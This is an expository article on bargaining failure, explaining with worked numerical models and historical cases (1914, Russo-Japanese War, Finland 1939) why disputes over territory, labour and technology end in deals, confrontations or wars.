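# Bargaining failure: why disputes over technological change end in a deal, a confrontation or a war

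## Why costly fights happen when a deal would serve both sides better

Bargaining failure occurs when the parties to a dispute fight or stay in a damaging deadlock even though some deal would have left each of them better off. Economists study it in strikes and lawsuits, and political scientists study it in wars and revolutions. It matters for technological change because a new weapon, machine or computer system usually leaves somebody weaker or poorer, and those who stand to lose can often resist. Workers can strike or break the machines, and governments can impose sanctions, sabotage a rival's programme or attack. Some of these disputes end in a settlement, while others drag on for years or end in war.

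The political scientist James Fearon gave the problem its best-known form in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). Both sides know before a war that they will lose lives and money in it. Both would have done better to agree at the start to whatever result the war produces, such as a new border. The problem is to explain why they didn't. Historians often treat only unwanted wars as puzzling, but the problem also applies to wars that leaders wanted, because a leader who expects to gain from a war should still prefer the same gain without fighting.

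The puzzle predates its application to war. Pantsios and Polachek (2017) trace a version of it to the economist John Hicks, who argued in 1932 that if strikes are costly, a firm and its workers would both gain by renegotiating the contract rather than going through a strike.

### The basic model

Suppose two sides, A and B, dispute a prize worth 1. If they fight, A takes the whole prize with probability 0.6 and B takes it with probability 0.4. Fighting costs each side 0.1, whoever wins. A can therefore expect 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 from a fight, and B can expect 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3.

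A should accept any share of at least 0.5. B needs to keep at least 0.3, so B will concede up to 0.7. Any deal that gives A between 0.5 and 0.7 is better than war for both sides, and these deals make up the bargaining range. In general, if A wins with probability *p* and the costs are *c*<sub>A</sub> and *c*<sub>B</sub>, the range runs from *p* − *c*<sub>A</sub> to *p* + *c*<sub>B</sub>. Its width is the sum of the two costs, here 0.2, which is the amount a fight would destroy.

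Changing the odds of victory shifts the range of acceptable deals but doesn't eliminate it. If A's chance of winning rises to 0.8, the range moves to between 0.7 and 0.9, so B gets a worse deal. In *Causes of War*, the economists Baliga and Sjöström (2024) point out that giving each side a share equal to its chance of winning always works in this model. At 0.6 and 0.4, each side gets the share a fight would bring on average and avoids the 0.1 it would lose by fighting.

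The width of the range of deals that both sides prefer to fighting depends on how large their losses from fighting would be relative to the prize. If the prize became ten times as valuable while those losses stayed the same, each side's loss would shrink to 0.01 of the prize, and the range would run only from 0.59 to 0.61. A deal would still be possible, but the parties could easily miss it.

What each side already holds determines whether either has a reason to threaten force. Robert Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, calls a state dissatisfied if it would do better by fighting than by living with the present division. If A already holds 0.55, neither side is dissatisfied. If A holds only 0.2, it would rather fight, and B must hand over another 0.3 to prevent war. B then keeps 0.5, more than the 0.3 it could expect from fighting. As long as both sides know the numbers and the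 deal will last, B should make the concession, however large it is.

Fearon's result rests on three assumptions, and none of them is very demanding:

- The sides recognise that there is one true probability of victory, even if their own estimates of it differ.
- Neither side likes gambling for its own sake. Fearon likens a leader who does to a compulsive gambler, and names Hitler as a possible exception. A dislike of risk widens the range.
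- The parties can divide the prize, or make up the difference in money or on some other issue. The United States bought Louisiana and Alaska, and in 1898 President McKinley looked into buying Cuba to avoid a war over it.

The model also treats each side as a single decision-maker with no illusions, which is a larger simplification. Governments, unions and firms all contain people with different things to gain or lose from the same fight.

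### Which explanations survive

Several familiar accounts of war are inadequate under this model because they explain why the two sides might fight but not why they would refuse a deal that is better for both.

One explanation for war is anarchy, the absence of a world government to punish aggressors. The theorist Kenneth Waltz argued that war occurs because there is "nothing to prevent it". That may be so, but a lack of prevention doesn't give states a reason to fight. As Fearon objects, the argument also leaves open how the lack of a central authority stops two governments from agreeing on something both prefer to fighting. The familiar account of the arms spiral has the same gap, since it explains why two sides that fear each other build up weapons but not why they fail to reach a settlement.

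Both sides can expect the gains from war to exceed the costs and still do better with a deal. In the example above, A expects a net 0.5 from fighting and B a net 0.3, but a 0.6 to 0.4 split gives each side more. Another common account, that war breaks out when both sides expect a net gain, is therefore incomplete. So is the usual explanation that declining powers fight now because they will be weaker later. The rising side has every reason to make concessions to prevent an attack while it is still weak, so a full explanation must include why it cannot.

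A few explanations remain. One side may have private information about its strength or willingness to fight, and a reason to bluff about it. The parties may face a commitment problem, in which a deal would help both but one would later gain by breaking it. The stakes may be indivisible, so that there is no way to split them that both sides prefer to fighting, although Fearon finds this less convincing than the first two explanations and Powell regards it as another form of commitment problem. Leaders may gain from a fight while others bear the losses, or may misjudge its consequences. Within a country, the losers from a reform may block it because they cannot trust its supporters' promises of compensation.

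The economist Chris Blattman gives a different list of causes, which Wiblin and Harris (2022) summarise in *Chris Blattman on the five reasons wars happen* as unchecked interests, intangible incentives such as revenge, uncertainty, commitment problems and misperceptions. In *Why did Russia attack Ukraine?*, Blattman also stresses that hostile rivals rarely fight, since war usually costs too much. Any explanation of war should therefore also account for its rarity. Hostility and anarchy are nearly always present, so neither can explain war alone. Fearon concedes that this objection applies to his own account as well, because private information is also a constant of international politics, and the theory has to specify when it leads to war and when it does not.

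### Settlement, confrontation and war

Disputes over a blocked reform or a new technology can end in three ways.

A *negotiated adjustment* is a settlement that allows or stops the change on terms the parties accept without fighting. The terms need not be fair, and they may be backed by the threat of force. For example, A's minimum of 0.5 comes entirely from what A could expect to win by fighting.

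An *escalating confrontation* is a dispute in which the parties impose growing losses on each other through sanctions, sabotage, arms building, raids or stoppages, without settling or going to all-out war. It can be as wasteful as a war. If each side loses 0.02 a year, the losses after five years equal those from the fight in the example.

A *war* is an attempt to settle the matter by large-scale organised violence.

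Confrontation deserves a category of its own because it can prevent a war. Schram (2020), in *When Deterrence Fails*, models a state whose rival is growing stronger. The state can accept the rise, go to war before it is complete, or slow it with low-level operations that Schram calls "hassling". *Hassling as Money Burning*, a theoretical note, treats such operations as minor, damaging and inconclusive, but argues that they can still prevent something worse. If the hassling would continue even after a major war, winning that war would be worth less, so the declining state has less reason to start one. A confrontation can therefore be a bargaining failure compared with a deal and still do less damage than the war it replaces.

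Hassling is still risky, however. In Schram's model, the rising state does not know how good its rival is at hassling, so it cannot tell how fast it can grow without provoking a response, and a rival that is better at hassling can end up worse off. The political scientist Levy, writing on preventive war, adds that a limited strike can grow into all-out war if the target responds with force.

### Strikes, sanctions and riots

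The same arithmetic applies to disputes that don't involve armies. *The Inefficient Use of Power* (Powell 2004) lists civil wars, revolutions, litigation, strikes, economic sanctions and international conflict as cases of the same puzzle. Using power consumes resources, so there is more to divide beforehand than afterwards.

A firm and a union disagree over how to split savings of $100 million from a new machine. A strike would, on average, end with the workers getting $60 million, and would cost each side $10 million in lost wages or sales. The workers should therefore accept anything above $50 million, and the firm should be willing to give them anything below $70 million. The numbers are the same as before, but the 0.6 now stands for an average share instead of a chance of total victory, because a strike seldom ends with one side taking everything.

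Sanctions also hurt both sides. When a government bans the sale of advanced chips to a rival, its own firms lose revenue and the rival loses its supply, and these losses continue until one side gives way. In a riot against machines, the owner loses equipment and the rioters risk prison or worse. Sharing part of the profit from the machines with them could well cost the owner less.

Bargaining often fails less inside a country, where courts can enforce contracts. But courts have much less power over whoever controls the government. Powell finds the same commitment problem in models of war between states and in models of coups and revolutions, where the group in power cannot make a binding promise about future taxes.

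### What is special about technology

Disputes over technology between states are about who will hold a capability, such as a weapon, a railway to a contested frontier or an advanced AI system. States can settle these disputes by agreeing to limits, inspections or shared access. Disputes within a country are usually about who bears the loss when a technology spreads, such as the workers whose skill it replaces or the officials whose power it reduces. Because the new technology often increases the total to be divided, the winners could in principle compensate the losers and still come out ahead.

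In both kinds of dispute, the disputed technology can also be a source of future power, unlike most prizes, such as a sum of money. A side that gives up a technological lead may therefore also lose ground in every later negotiation.

In the example, suppose that B lets A complete a new weapon, which raises A's chance of winning a later fight from 0.6 to 0.9. The bargaining range then moves from 0.5–0.7 to 0.8–1.0, and B's expected payoff from fighting falls from 0.3 to zero. Even if the weapon was worth little in itself, B has given up bargaining power in the next round.

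Fearon (1996), in *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power*, modelled when bargaining over territory leads to war. In each period one state demands a new division, and the other accepts or fights. The odds of winning a war depend on the land each side held in the previous period. If small transfers of land shift these odds only slightly, the weaker state does not fight, even though every concession invites another. The stronger state takes a little at a time, never enough to make war worthwhile for the weaker one. These concessions may stop at a stable balance or, where extra territory adds a great deal to military strength, continue until one state has all but disappeared. War becomes possible when a small transfer makes the odds jump, as when an army gains a foothold across a river or a mountain range.

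New technologies seem more likely than land to produce such jumps, since a half-finished railway carries few troops to the front. According to Levy, Japanese leaders chose war in 1904 partly because they expected Russian power in East Asia to jump once the Trans-Siberian railway was complete. But disputes over technology leave room for deals that border disputes do not, because two states can both possess the same know-how, while one state gains territory only if another loses it.

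The effect also operates inside countries. A machine that lets a mill run with few skilled workers lowers wages now and makes the next strike less costly for the owner. Fearon suggests similar cases among firms, where a larger market share helps in a future price war, and among political parties, where current electoral rules determine how many seats each party wins later.

### Preventive and preemptive attack

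Fear of a rival's strength can lead to two kinds of war. Baliga and Sjöström call a war preventive if it is fought to stop a long-term shift in the balance of power, and preemptive if it is fought to forestall an attack that seems imminent.

A preemptive attack makes sense only if striking first brings an advantage. Suppose two sides are fighting over a prize worth 1, and fighting costs each of them 0.1. A wins with probability 0.75 if it strikes first but only 0.45 if B does. A can then expect 0.65 from a surprise attack, and B can expect 0.45. A deal that kept both from attacking would have to give them at least 1.10 in total, which is more than the prize is worth. Both would still prefer a peaceful split to a fight on even terms, but neither can trust the other not to attack. Fearon compares them to two gunslingers in a town with no sheriff, who would each rather live in peace than duel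 but would most like to shoot the other in the back.

Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages alone caused World War I, the usual example of a preemptive war. European leaders in 1914 believed strongly in the advantage of striking first, but they had lived at peace with the same weapons until that July, and they began to worry about who would strike first only late in the crisis. First-strike advantages more plausibly narrow the bargaining range and make other problems harder to solve.

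A preventive attack does not require any sign that the rival is about to strike, or that it ever will. In Fearon's account, the declining side fears the peace it will have to accept later. He interprets the 1991 war over Kuwait this way. Nobody expected Iraq to invade the United States, but an Iraq that dominated the oil supply would have had great leverage over it. A technology still under development creates the same motive, because it is easiest to stop before it works. Fearon judges preventive motives to be the more common of the two, and cites the historian A. J. P. Taylor, who held that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war.

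## The view that hidden information causes war

On this view, wars happen because each side knows things about itself that it cannot credibly tell the other. A government knows its war plans and the quality of its troops, and has some idea of how many casualties its public will tolerate, but its rival has to guess. If the rival underestimates the government's strength or willingness to fight, it may demand more than the government will give up, and the two sides fight even though a smaller demand would have settled the dispute.

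The historian Geoffrey Blainey argued that wars usually begin when two nations disagree about their relative strength. If both sides feel certain of victory and each would lose the equivalent of 0.1 of the prize by fighting, each insists on at least 0.9 of it, and no division can satisfy both. Blainey attributed such optimism largely to national moods and wishful thinking. Fearon wanted an explanation that would also hold for clear-headed leaders. Two fully rational leaders with the same information should reach the same estimate, so if they disagree, at least one must know something the other doesn't. But then each should distrust their own estimate. Both would also gain by talking and pooling what they know, so ignorance alone can't explain a war.

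Fearon argues that governments want to avoid war but also want a good deal. A government gets better terms if it appears stronger or more determined than it is, so it has a reason to exaggerate. It may also hide its strength to keep an attack a surprise, or hide its willingness to fight to avoid looking like the aggressor. The rival knows this and discounts what the government says, even when it is true.

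Fearon finds both kinds of misrepresentation in July 1914. On 21 July the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate Austrian threats or military measures against Serbia. The warning had little effect in Berlin, where the state secretary, Jagow, had predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg" three days earlier. The German chancellor, Bethmann Hollweg, concealed how firmly Germany backed Austria, because looking like the aggressor could lose him Social Democratic support and turn British opinion against Germany. For the same reason he avoided asking Britain directly what it would do. The British foreign secretary, Grey, may not have seen the need for a stronger warning until 29 July, when Austria and Germany could no longer back down easily.

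### Gambling on a better deal

A small change to the basic model shows how uncertainty leads to war. A still wins with probability 0.6 and expects 0.5 from a war after costs, but it no longer knows B's cost of fighting. A tough B would lose only 0.05, so it expects 0.4 − 0.05 = 0.35 from a war. A weak B would lose 0.25 and expects 0.15. A makes one demand, and B either accepts it or fights.

If A demands 0.65, B keeps 0.35, and even a tough B will accept that. If A demands 0.85, B keeps only 0.15. A weak B accepts this, but a tough B fights. Where *q* is the chance that B is tough, the higher demand is worth on average

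0.85(1 − *q*) + 0.5*q* = 0.85 − 0.35*q*.

This is more than the 0.65 A gets from the safe demand whenever *q* is below 4/7, or about 57%. If there is a 30% chance that B is tough, the gamble is worth 0.745 to A, so A gambles and war follows 30% of the time.

Neither side has miscalculated. A knows that a tough B would have accepted the lower demand, and A would rather have 0.65 than a war. But A can't offer good terms to a tough B without also offering them to a weak B. Powell calls this a risk-return trade-off, because a more generous offer makes war less likely but leaves less for the side that makes it.

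A can't find out B's type by asking, because a weak B that passed for tough would keep 0.35 instead of 0.15, so both types give the same answer. Fearon proves that if announcements don't themselves change either side's payoffs, and A doesn't choose its demand at random, they affect neither the demand nor the risk of war. The result may not hold when several issues are at stake. Trager, in *Multi Dimensional Diplomacy*, draws on work by Chakraborty and Harbaugh, who showed that such talk can convey information when it covers several issues, even where talk about a single issue could not. For example, a government that says it cares more about a border than about fishing rights weakens its bargaining position on fishing, so its rival has some reason to believe it.

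Hidden costs are the easier problem to solve. Baliga and Sjöström note that a mediator could still guarantee peace by proposing the 0.6 to 0.4 split, which A and either type of B prefer to fighting. However, A may not welcome the mediator, because its own gamble is worth 0.745, more than the split would give it.

Hidden strength can make some risk of war unavoidable. Suppose A and B dispute a prize worth 1, and each side loses 0.1 by fighting, whoever wins. B would win with probability 0.8 if it is strong and 0.2 if it is weak, and A thinks there is a 30% chance that B is strong. A strong B won't settle for less than 0.7. If claiming to be strong secured 0.7 without any risk of war, a weak B would make the same claim. A would then always be left with 0.3, so it would refuse the deal and attack, which gives it an expected 0.52. A strong B can therefore get its larger share only by accepting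 a risk of war that a weak B would not accept. Baliga and Sjöström's formula puts the minimum chance of war in this example at about 18% under any bargaining procedure, even with a binding treaty.

The war between Russia and Japan in 1904 seems to fit this pattern. Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. Japan had far better intelligence about Russian forces in the region, and it knew how much a decade of reform had improved its own army. Fearon argues that Japan could not use this knowledge in negotiations. The Russians had no reason to believe boasts about Japanese troops, and explaining how Japan planned to win would have made winning harder. Russia expected that Japan would not dare to attack, so it offered no real compromise over Korea or Manchuria. This explanation is compatible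 with Levy's point about the Trans-Siberian railway, because the railway gave Japan a reason to hurry and Russian overconfidence prevented a settlement.

### Making a claim believable

A government can make a claim credible by doing something it would be unwilling to do if the claim were false. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) distinguishes two such costly signals. Leaders *sink costs* when they pay in advance, for example by mobilising troops. They *tie their hands* when they ensure that failing to carry out a threat would hurt them later, usually because voters or colleagues would punish them for backing down.

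Suppose two governments each promise to defend an ally. The ally's safety is worth 0.5 to one and 0.1 to the other, and stationing troops there costs 0.2. Only the first government would pay for the troops, so a rival that sees them learns that the government values the ally's safety at more than 0.2, which it could not learn from the promise alone. A leader who instead makes a public vow loses nothing if the rival gives way, but if the rival stands firm, a leader who did not mean it could have to choose between an unwanted war and humiliation.

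The Soviet hold on Eastern Europe after 1945 is a case of tied hands. Baliga and Sjöström, following the economist Thomas Schelling, recount that the Soviet Union could not have retreated without a huge loss of prestige, which made its commitment to defend the territory credible. The United States also had trouble making its distant commitments credible. Reiter (2025), in the introduction *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*, describes how Schelling's idea of tying hands offered a solution.

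The starkest example of a sunk-cost signal is fighting a war that a country expects to lose. Fearon suggests that Finland fought the far larger Soviet Union partly to gain a reputation for being hard to subjugate. The Finns could not recover their losses whatever Moscow did next, but by fighting they had shown that they would be hard to rule.

In Fearon's 1997 model, leaders do better on average by tying their hands than by sinking costs, although tying hands carries a greater risk of war. Many military measures do both. Mobilising an army, for example, costs money and makes retreat more embarrassing. The risk of war is hard to remove because it is often what makes the signal convincing. A government that would eventually give way is less willing to take steps that might start a war, so a determined government may take them to prove its resolve.

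### What a long confrontation reveals

Escalation can reveal information even when neither side attacks. In Fearon's *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (1994), two leaders in a crisis choose at each moment whether to attack, back down or escalate. The longer the public confrontation lasts, the greater the political penalty for backing down. This rising penalty lets each leader learn whether the other would prefer war to the settlement on offer.

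The earlier gamble roughly illustrates this. A starts with a 30% belief that B is tough. It imposes sanctions and holds out for 0.85 instead of making a final demand. Suppose half of all weak Bs give in during the first round, and half of the rest during the second, while a tough B never does. If B is still resisting after one round, A should raise its estimate to 46%. After two rounds the estimate reaches 63%, which is above the 57% threshold, and A does better to settle for 0.65. The sanctions hurt both sides but prevented a war that an immediate ultimatum would have risked.

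This may be why some confrontations drag on and then end in a deal that was possible from the start. A had no good reason to offer it until B had held out. The same process can also end in war. Holding out is informative because the penalty for retreat keeps rising, but that penalty can also leave two determined governments unable to back down on acceptable terms.

### Fighting as a source of information

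If disagreement about strength starts wars, fighting should help to end them, since battles are more convincing evidence of strength than diplomats' claims. Most wars between states do end in a negotiated settlement rather than the total defeat of one side. Baliga and Sjöström add that it may take a great deal of fighting for the two sides' beliefs to converge. Two years after Russia attacked Ukraine, opinions about how the war would end still differed sharply. Fearon suggests that some states may even seek a war to show others their strength, such as a rising power that wants recognition or an apparently declining one that is still strong.

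But the sides can exchange offers while they fight, and refusing an offer reveals information too. In Fearon and Jin's model (*Armed Conflict Bargaining*, 2021), a government makes repeated offers to a rebel group that knows more about itself than the government does. If the rebels' costs are the only thing hidden, the war is short. The government can't stop itself from improving a rejected offer, so weak rebels lose little by refusing, and the government soon offers terms that strong rebels would accept. In one example, the war lasts at most three months with monthly offers and at most three days with daily offers.

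Fighting can last longer when the government does not know how strong the rebels are. Fearon and Jin return to the example with monthly offers and change only the rebels' chance of winning a fight to the finish, from 50% for both types to 51% for strong rebels and 49% for weak ones. The longest possible war grows from three months to nine. The government now hesitates to raise its offer because terms that would satisfy strong rebels would be worse for it than fighting if the rebels were weak. Fearon and Jin compare the government to someone buying a used car from a seller who knows the car's faults.

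### Powell's objections

Powell doubts that hidden information can explain the longest wars. The 78 wars between states from 1816 to 1985 lasted about fifteen months on average, and only six lasted five years or more. Civil wars are much longer. Of 123 that began between 1945 and 1999, 70 lasted at least five years and 39 at least ten. If uncertainty keeps a war going, the two sides must still be uncertain after years of combat. But Powell cites Fearon's own finding that after a few years, fighters in an insurgency usually understand each other's abilities and resolve well.

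Powell also objects that learning more has sometimes made war more likely, as it seems to have done for Britain before 1939. After Germany annexed Austria in 1938, Alexander Cadogan, the senior official at the Foreign Office, thought this might be a first step eastwards but warned against rushing to conclusions. Once Hitler had occupied the rest of Czechoslovakia, Britain became more confident about what kind of adversary it faced, and less willing to satisfy him. A few days before the war, the foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, wrote that he saw no way of accommodating Hitler if he really wanted land in the East. In the standard models, by contrast, a state that knows what its rival requires will always concede it, which would mean that Britain went to war because it did not know what would satisfy Hitler and offered too little.

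A defender of the information view could reply that Hitler misjudged Britain, which had backed down over Czechoslovakia and might have done so again over Poland. Powell grants that this could account for the events of 1939. It fits the German air offensive and invasion plans of summer 1940 much less well. Powell concludes that some adversaries would fight even if they knew everything about each other, and looks for the reason in commitment problems caused by shifting power.

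### Fighting rather than bargaining

Later work partly answers the objection about long wars. *Fighting rather than Bargaining* (Fearon 2007) starts from the observation that combatants often go months or years without making any offer the other side might accept. In its model, a government and a rebel group dispute a stream of revenue. The rebels are either too strong to be defeated or weak enough that they may collapse at any time, and only they know which.

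The government would like to make a modest offer that only weak rebels would accept. But rebels who accepted it would reveal that they were weak, and the government could then cut the payment to the little they could expect from fighting on. Economists call this a ratchet effect, and it leads weak rebels to refuse the offer. A large payment in advance doesn't solve the problem, because strong rebels would take the money and go back to war. Since offers can't separate the weak from the strong, the government fights to find out which it faces.

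An example shows how long this can take. Suppose the revenue is 1 a year. During the war the government keeps 0.4, the rebels get 0.3, and the fighting destroys the rest. Strong rebels will accept a settlement worth 0.3 a year, which would leave the government with 0.7, so each year of war costs the government 0.3. Victory would permanently save it the annual payment of 0.3, which is worth 6 today if it discounts the future at 5% a year. Weak rebels collapse at a rate of 0.5 a year, so they would last two years on average in a fight to the finish. If the chance that the rebels are weak is 10%, the expected gain from fighting is 0.1 × 0.5 × 6 = 0.3 a year, which equals the cost, so the government fights if the chance is higher than that.

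Suppose the government begins 60% sure that the rebels are weak. Its confidence drops as they survive, but by Fearon's formula it takes about 5.2 years to fall to 10%. Until then the government makes no serious offer. It then offers terms that strong rebels would accept, and surviving rebels of either type take them. The war lasts for years even though both sides act rationally.

Fearon and Jin note that the same kind of model could describe a firm and a union, where the firm doesn't know how long the union can sustain a strike. A union that quickly accepts poor terms for a new machine may show that it could not have held out, and the firm can then ask for more at the next round. An enforceable contract protects the union while it lasts, but rebels can seldom count on having one.

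Fearon and Jin find some support for the theory in the demands leaders make during a war. In a 2009 study of 22 decision points in six major wars, Reiter found that leaders often kept or even raised their demands after serious defeats, partly because they feared that concessions would signal weakness. If honest overoptimism were the only cause of war, the sides should adjust their demands as battles go for or against them. Many wars also end in a settlement, whereas fighting should continue until one side wins outright if shifting power is the only cause.

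Much of Powell's case still holds despite this reply. Fearon and Jin themselves take the very long duration of many civil wars as a sign that neither side can trust promises to share power. The ratchet effect also does not explain Britain's decision in 1939. In the 2007 paper, Fearon attributes the Allies' later refusal to bargain with Hitler largely to their belief that no deal with him would hold.

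In Fearon's 2007 model, long wars also depend on a commitment problem, because the government cannot bind itself to its first offer. If it could, weak rebels could accept safely, and the war would shrink to almost nothing as offers became more frequent. Fearon therefore gave up the sharp distinction that *Rationalist Explanations for War* had made between hidden information and commitment problems. The distinction still matters to a mediator. Better military analysis may help two sides that are both too optimistic, but rebels who fear that accepting a deal will bring harsher demands need someone to guarantee its terms.

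## The view that shifting power causes war

Two sides can agree on who would win a war and how much damage it would do, and still fight because the balance of power between them is about to change. The rising side has good reason to promise generous terms now, but it will have no reason to keep that promise once it is stronger, and no court can force a government to keep it. The declining side may then do better by fighting while it still has the advantage. War can start this way even if neither side bluffs, miscalculates or wants conquest for its own sake.

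### Why the promise fails

Suppose two states must divide a prize worth 1 in each of two periods. A war in the first period decides who gets the prize in both periods and costs each side 0.1. The declining state would win a war with probability 0.8 in the first period but only 0.2 in the second. The rising state makes the offers.

The declining state can expect 0.8 × 2 − 0.1 = 1.5 from fighting now. If it waits, it can get at most the whole first prize, worth 1, from the rising state. In the second period it could expect only 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1 from a war, so the rising state will offer it only 0.1. Waiting therefore brings at most 1.1, which is less than 1.5, so the declining state attacks.

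Both sides know this war is wasteful. The rising state expects only 0.3 from it. If the rising state could commit to handing over 0.8 in each period, the declining state would get 1.6 and the rising state 0.4, which is better than war for both. But when the second transfer is due, the rising state can get away with handing over only 0.1.

A smaller decline doesn't lead to war. If the declining state would still have a 0.7 chance of winning a war in the second period, it could expect 0.6 from fighting then, so waiting is worth up to 1.6. The rising state can keep the peace by offering 0.9 now and 0.6 later. In this example, the states can avoid war as long as the declining state's later chance of winning is at least 0.6.

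Two remedies that work in business don't work here. Firms that deal with each other repeatedly often keep their bargains because cheating would lose them future trade. But Baliga and Sjöström point out that a state that loses an all-out war may never get the chance to retaliate. The rising state could also try to borrow against its future gains. A loan of 0.4 would let it pay the declining state 1.4 now and 0.1 later, enough to prevent the war. But the lender would face the same problem as the declining state, because nothing could make the rising state repay.

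Fearon finds this logic in July 1914, when German leaders feared the growth of Russian military power. Even if Russia never attacked, a stronger Russia could pursue a more aggressive policy in the Balkans and endanger the stability of Austria-Hungary, Germany's ally. Russia might have liked to promise restraint in return for peace, but the promise was so plainly unenforceable that it wasn't worth making. Fearon doesn't claim that this fear alone caused the war. German leaders seem to have hoped at first that Russia would accept Austria's demands on Serbia, but their fear of decline made them more willing to risk a refusal.

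### How large and how fast the shift must be

Powell gives a general condition for this kind of breakdown. To keep the peace, the rising state can offer everything available today, plus whatever is left tomorrow after it has taken what it could then win by force. It cannot credibly offer more. War follows if the declining state can get more than this by fighting now. With some rearrangement, the condition is

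δ*M*<sub>R</sub>(*t* + 1) − *M*<sub>R</sub>(*t*) > *B* − [*M*<sub>R</sub>(*t*) + *M*<sub>D</sub>(*t*)].

Here *M*<sub>R</sub> and *M*<sub>D</sub> are what the rising and the declining state can each expect from fighting, *B* is the value of everything still to be divided, and δ is the weight the states put on the next period's payoffs compared with this one's. War follows when the rising state's gain in strength from one period to the next (the left side) is larger than what the two states save by not fighting (the right side).

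In the example, with δ equal to 1, the rising state could expect 0.3 from a war in the first period and 0.7 from a war in the second. This shift of 0.4 is larger than the 0.2 that peace saves. War would happen even if the declining state made the offers. It could then demand 0.3 in the second period instead of 0.1, but its total from peace would be 1.3, still less than the 1.5 it expects from war. Who makes the offers matters only for milder declines, where the declining state's later chance of winning is between 0.4 and 0.6.

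The speed of the shift matters because the rising state can offer the declining state only what there is to divide before the rising state grows stronger. Suppose the dispute lasts four periods, with a prize of 1 to divide in each, and the declining state's chance of winning a war falls from 0.8 to 0.35. If the whole fall comes after the first period, fighting at once is worth 3.1 to the declining state and waiting is worth at most 1.95. If the chance instead falls to 0.75, then 0.65, and reaches 0.35 only in the last period, waiting is worth up to 3.15. Waiting is also slightly better than fighting in the second and third periods, so the declining state never attacks.

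The size of the shift needed to cause war also depends on whether the damage from war lasts. Powell assumes that war permanently destroys a fraction *d* of the prize. If the states care about the future almost as much as the present, the rising state's chance of winning must then increase by more than *d*/(1 − *d*) to cause a preventive war. If war would destroy 20% of the prize, the increase must exceed 0.25. If it would destroy half, no increase is large enough. Baliga and Sjöström instead treat the cost of war as a one-time loss. Even a small shift can then make peace impossible if it is permanent and the states are patient enough, because the loss is small compared with the value of a permanently larger share. A declining state is therefore much more likely to attack if it expects a short war and a quick recovery than if it expects lasting ruin.

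### Restraint as a loss of power

Surprise attacks fit the same pattern. Suppose A and B dispute a prize worth 1. A wins with probability 0.8 if it strikes first and 0.4 if B does, and each side loses 0.1 by fighting. A then needs at least 0.7 to refrain from attacking and B needs 0.5. These add up to more than 1, so no division of the prize can satisfy both.

Powell shows that a first-strike advantage is also a case of shifting power, because a state that negotiates gives its rival the chance to strike first. If A holds back, its chance of winning could fall from 0.8 to 0.4, a larger loss than the 0.2 that peace would save. If A's chances were 0.65 and 0.5 instead, the drop would be only 0.15, and a settlement could hold.

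Fearon distinguishes better odds for the side that strikes first, which have this effect, from two other things that people call an offensive advantage. If a state merely loses less by attacking than by defending, the range of workable deals narrows but the commitment problem doesn't arise. If weapons make total victory and total defeat both more likely, war becomes riskier, and states that care most about survival may become more cautious.

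### Concessions that strengthen the other side

An agreement can itself shift power if it transfers a source of strength, whereas in the examples so far power shifts whatever the two sides agree. In 1939 the Soviet Union demanded some tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland, which Stalin seems to have thought necessary for the defence of Leningrad. Fearon writes that the Finns refused largely because they expected him to use the islands to press for more. Both sides might have preferred a limited transfer to the war that followed, if Stalin could have bound himself to demand nothing further.

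Baliga and Sjöström name this problem Ethelred's trap, after the English king who paid Danish invaders to leave and found that they came back. In one of their numerical cases, A and B divide land worth 1, and war costs each 0.1. B's chance of winning is 0.5 plus 0.4 times its share of the land. If B holds 0.1, it wins with probability 0.54 and can expect 0.44 from a war, so it wants more land. If land had no effect on strength, A could satisfy B by raising B's share to 0.44. But the extra land makes B stronger, which raises the share that would satisfy it, and B is content only once it holds two-thirds. A can expect 0.36 from fighting immediately, so it won't concede more than 0.64, and no division satisfies both.

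This trap depends on B being able to use its new land at once. In Fearon's model of salami tactics, land gained in one period strengthens an army only in the next. A can then avoid war by giving up one slice at a time, because B would rather take today's slice and wait for the next one than fight. With the same link between land and strength, A would concede land until B held a little over four-fifths of it, but war would never break out.

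Each concession can be very small. In one example, each state's chance of winning a war equals its share of the land. The state facing demands gives next year's payoffs 90% of the weight of this year's, and war would do it damage worth half a year's enjoyment of all the land. If land didn't affect strength, its rival could demand an extra 5% of the land once and keep it. Because losing land does weaken the threatened state, it resists harder, and the rival can take only 0.5% a year. After ten years the rival has taken the same 5%, and it keeps taking more until the threatened state has no land left.

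Disputes over technology are often hard to settle because a concession also shifts power. A state that lets a rival's weapons programme continue gives the rival something it wants and makes the programme harder to stop the next year. Where strength grows with each additional ship or missile, two states can still trade concessions in small steps. Other programmes, like the Trans-Siberian railway, change the balance of power suddenly once they are complete. *Bargaining over power* (Chadefaux, 2011) cites a state's first nuclear weapon as an example. In such cases, a rising state may have to choose between giving up nearly everything and giving up too little to reassure its rival.

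Researchers disagree about how large such a jump must be to cause war. In Fearon's model, a jump of any size can be enough if the states are very patient. Powell shows that this result depends partly on which state proposes the terms. If the dissatisfied state does, even a small jump can cause war. If the other state does and war destroys a lasting share of the prize, the jump must be at least *d*/(1 − *d*), the same threshold as for preventive war. A river crossing might not be enough, while a decisive new weapon could be.

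Powell treats an indivisible prize as a commitment problem because two states that can't split a territory could still toss a coin for it. If the coin were weighted to match their chances in a war, each would have the same chance of getting the territory without the destruction. They don't do this because the loser could ignore the result and attack anyway. Powell compares the coin toss to arbitration in a contract dispute, which saves both parties the cost of a trial only if the loser cannot then go to court.

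### Can the rising side limit its own strength?

A rising state that risks being attacked because it will become too strong could choose to limit its own strength. Chadefaux builds this objection into a model in which two states bargain over their military resources as well as territory. In the basic version, they never fight, however large or fast the expected shift in power. In the two-period example, the rising state could give up enough ships or troops to leave its rival with a 0.7 chance of winning a war in the second period. The rising state would then get 0.5 in total, compared with 0.3 from the war it would otherwise face.

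Some states have limited their own forces to make war less likely. After the First World War the United States was building a navy that would overtake Britain's, but at the Washington conference of 1922 it accepted limits that involved destroying 15 existing ships and 11 unfinished ones. In the eighteenth century the French minister Choiseul kept France's navy at two-thirds the size of Britain's to avoid provoking a preventive attack. Governments have used similar measures to guard against surprise attack, such as demilitarised zones, withdrawals from a border and the Soviet leader Gorbachev's cut of 500,000 troops in 1988.

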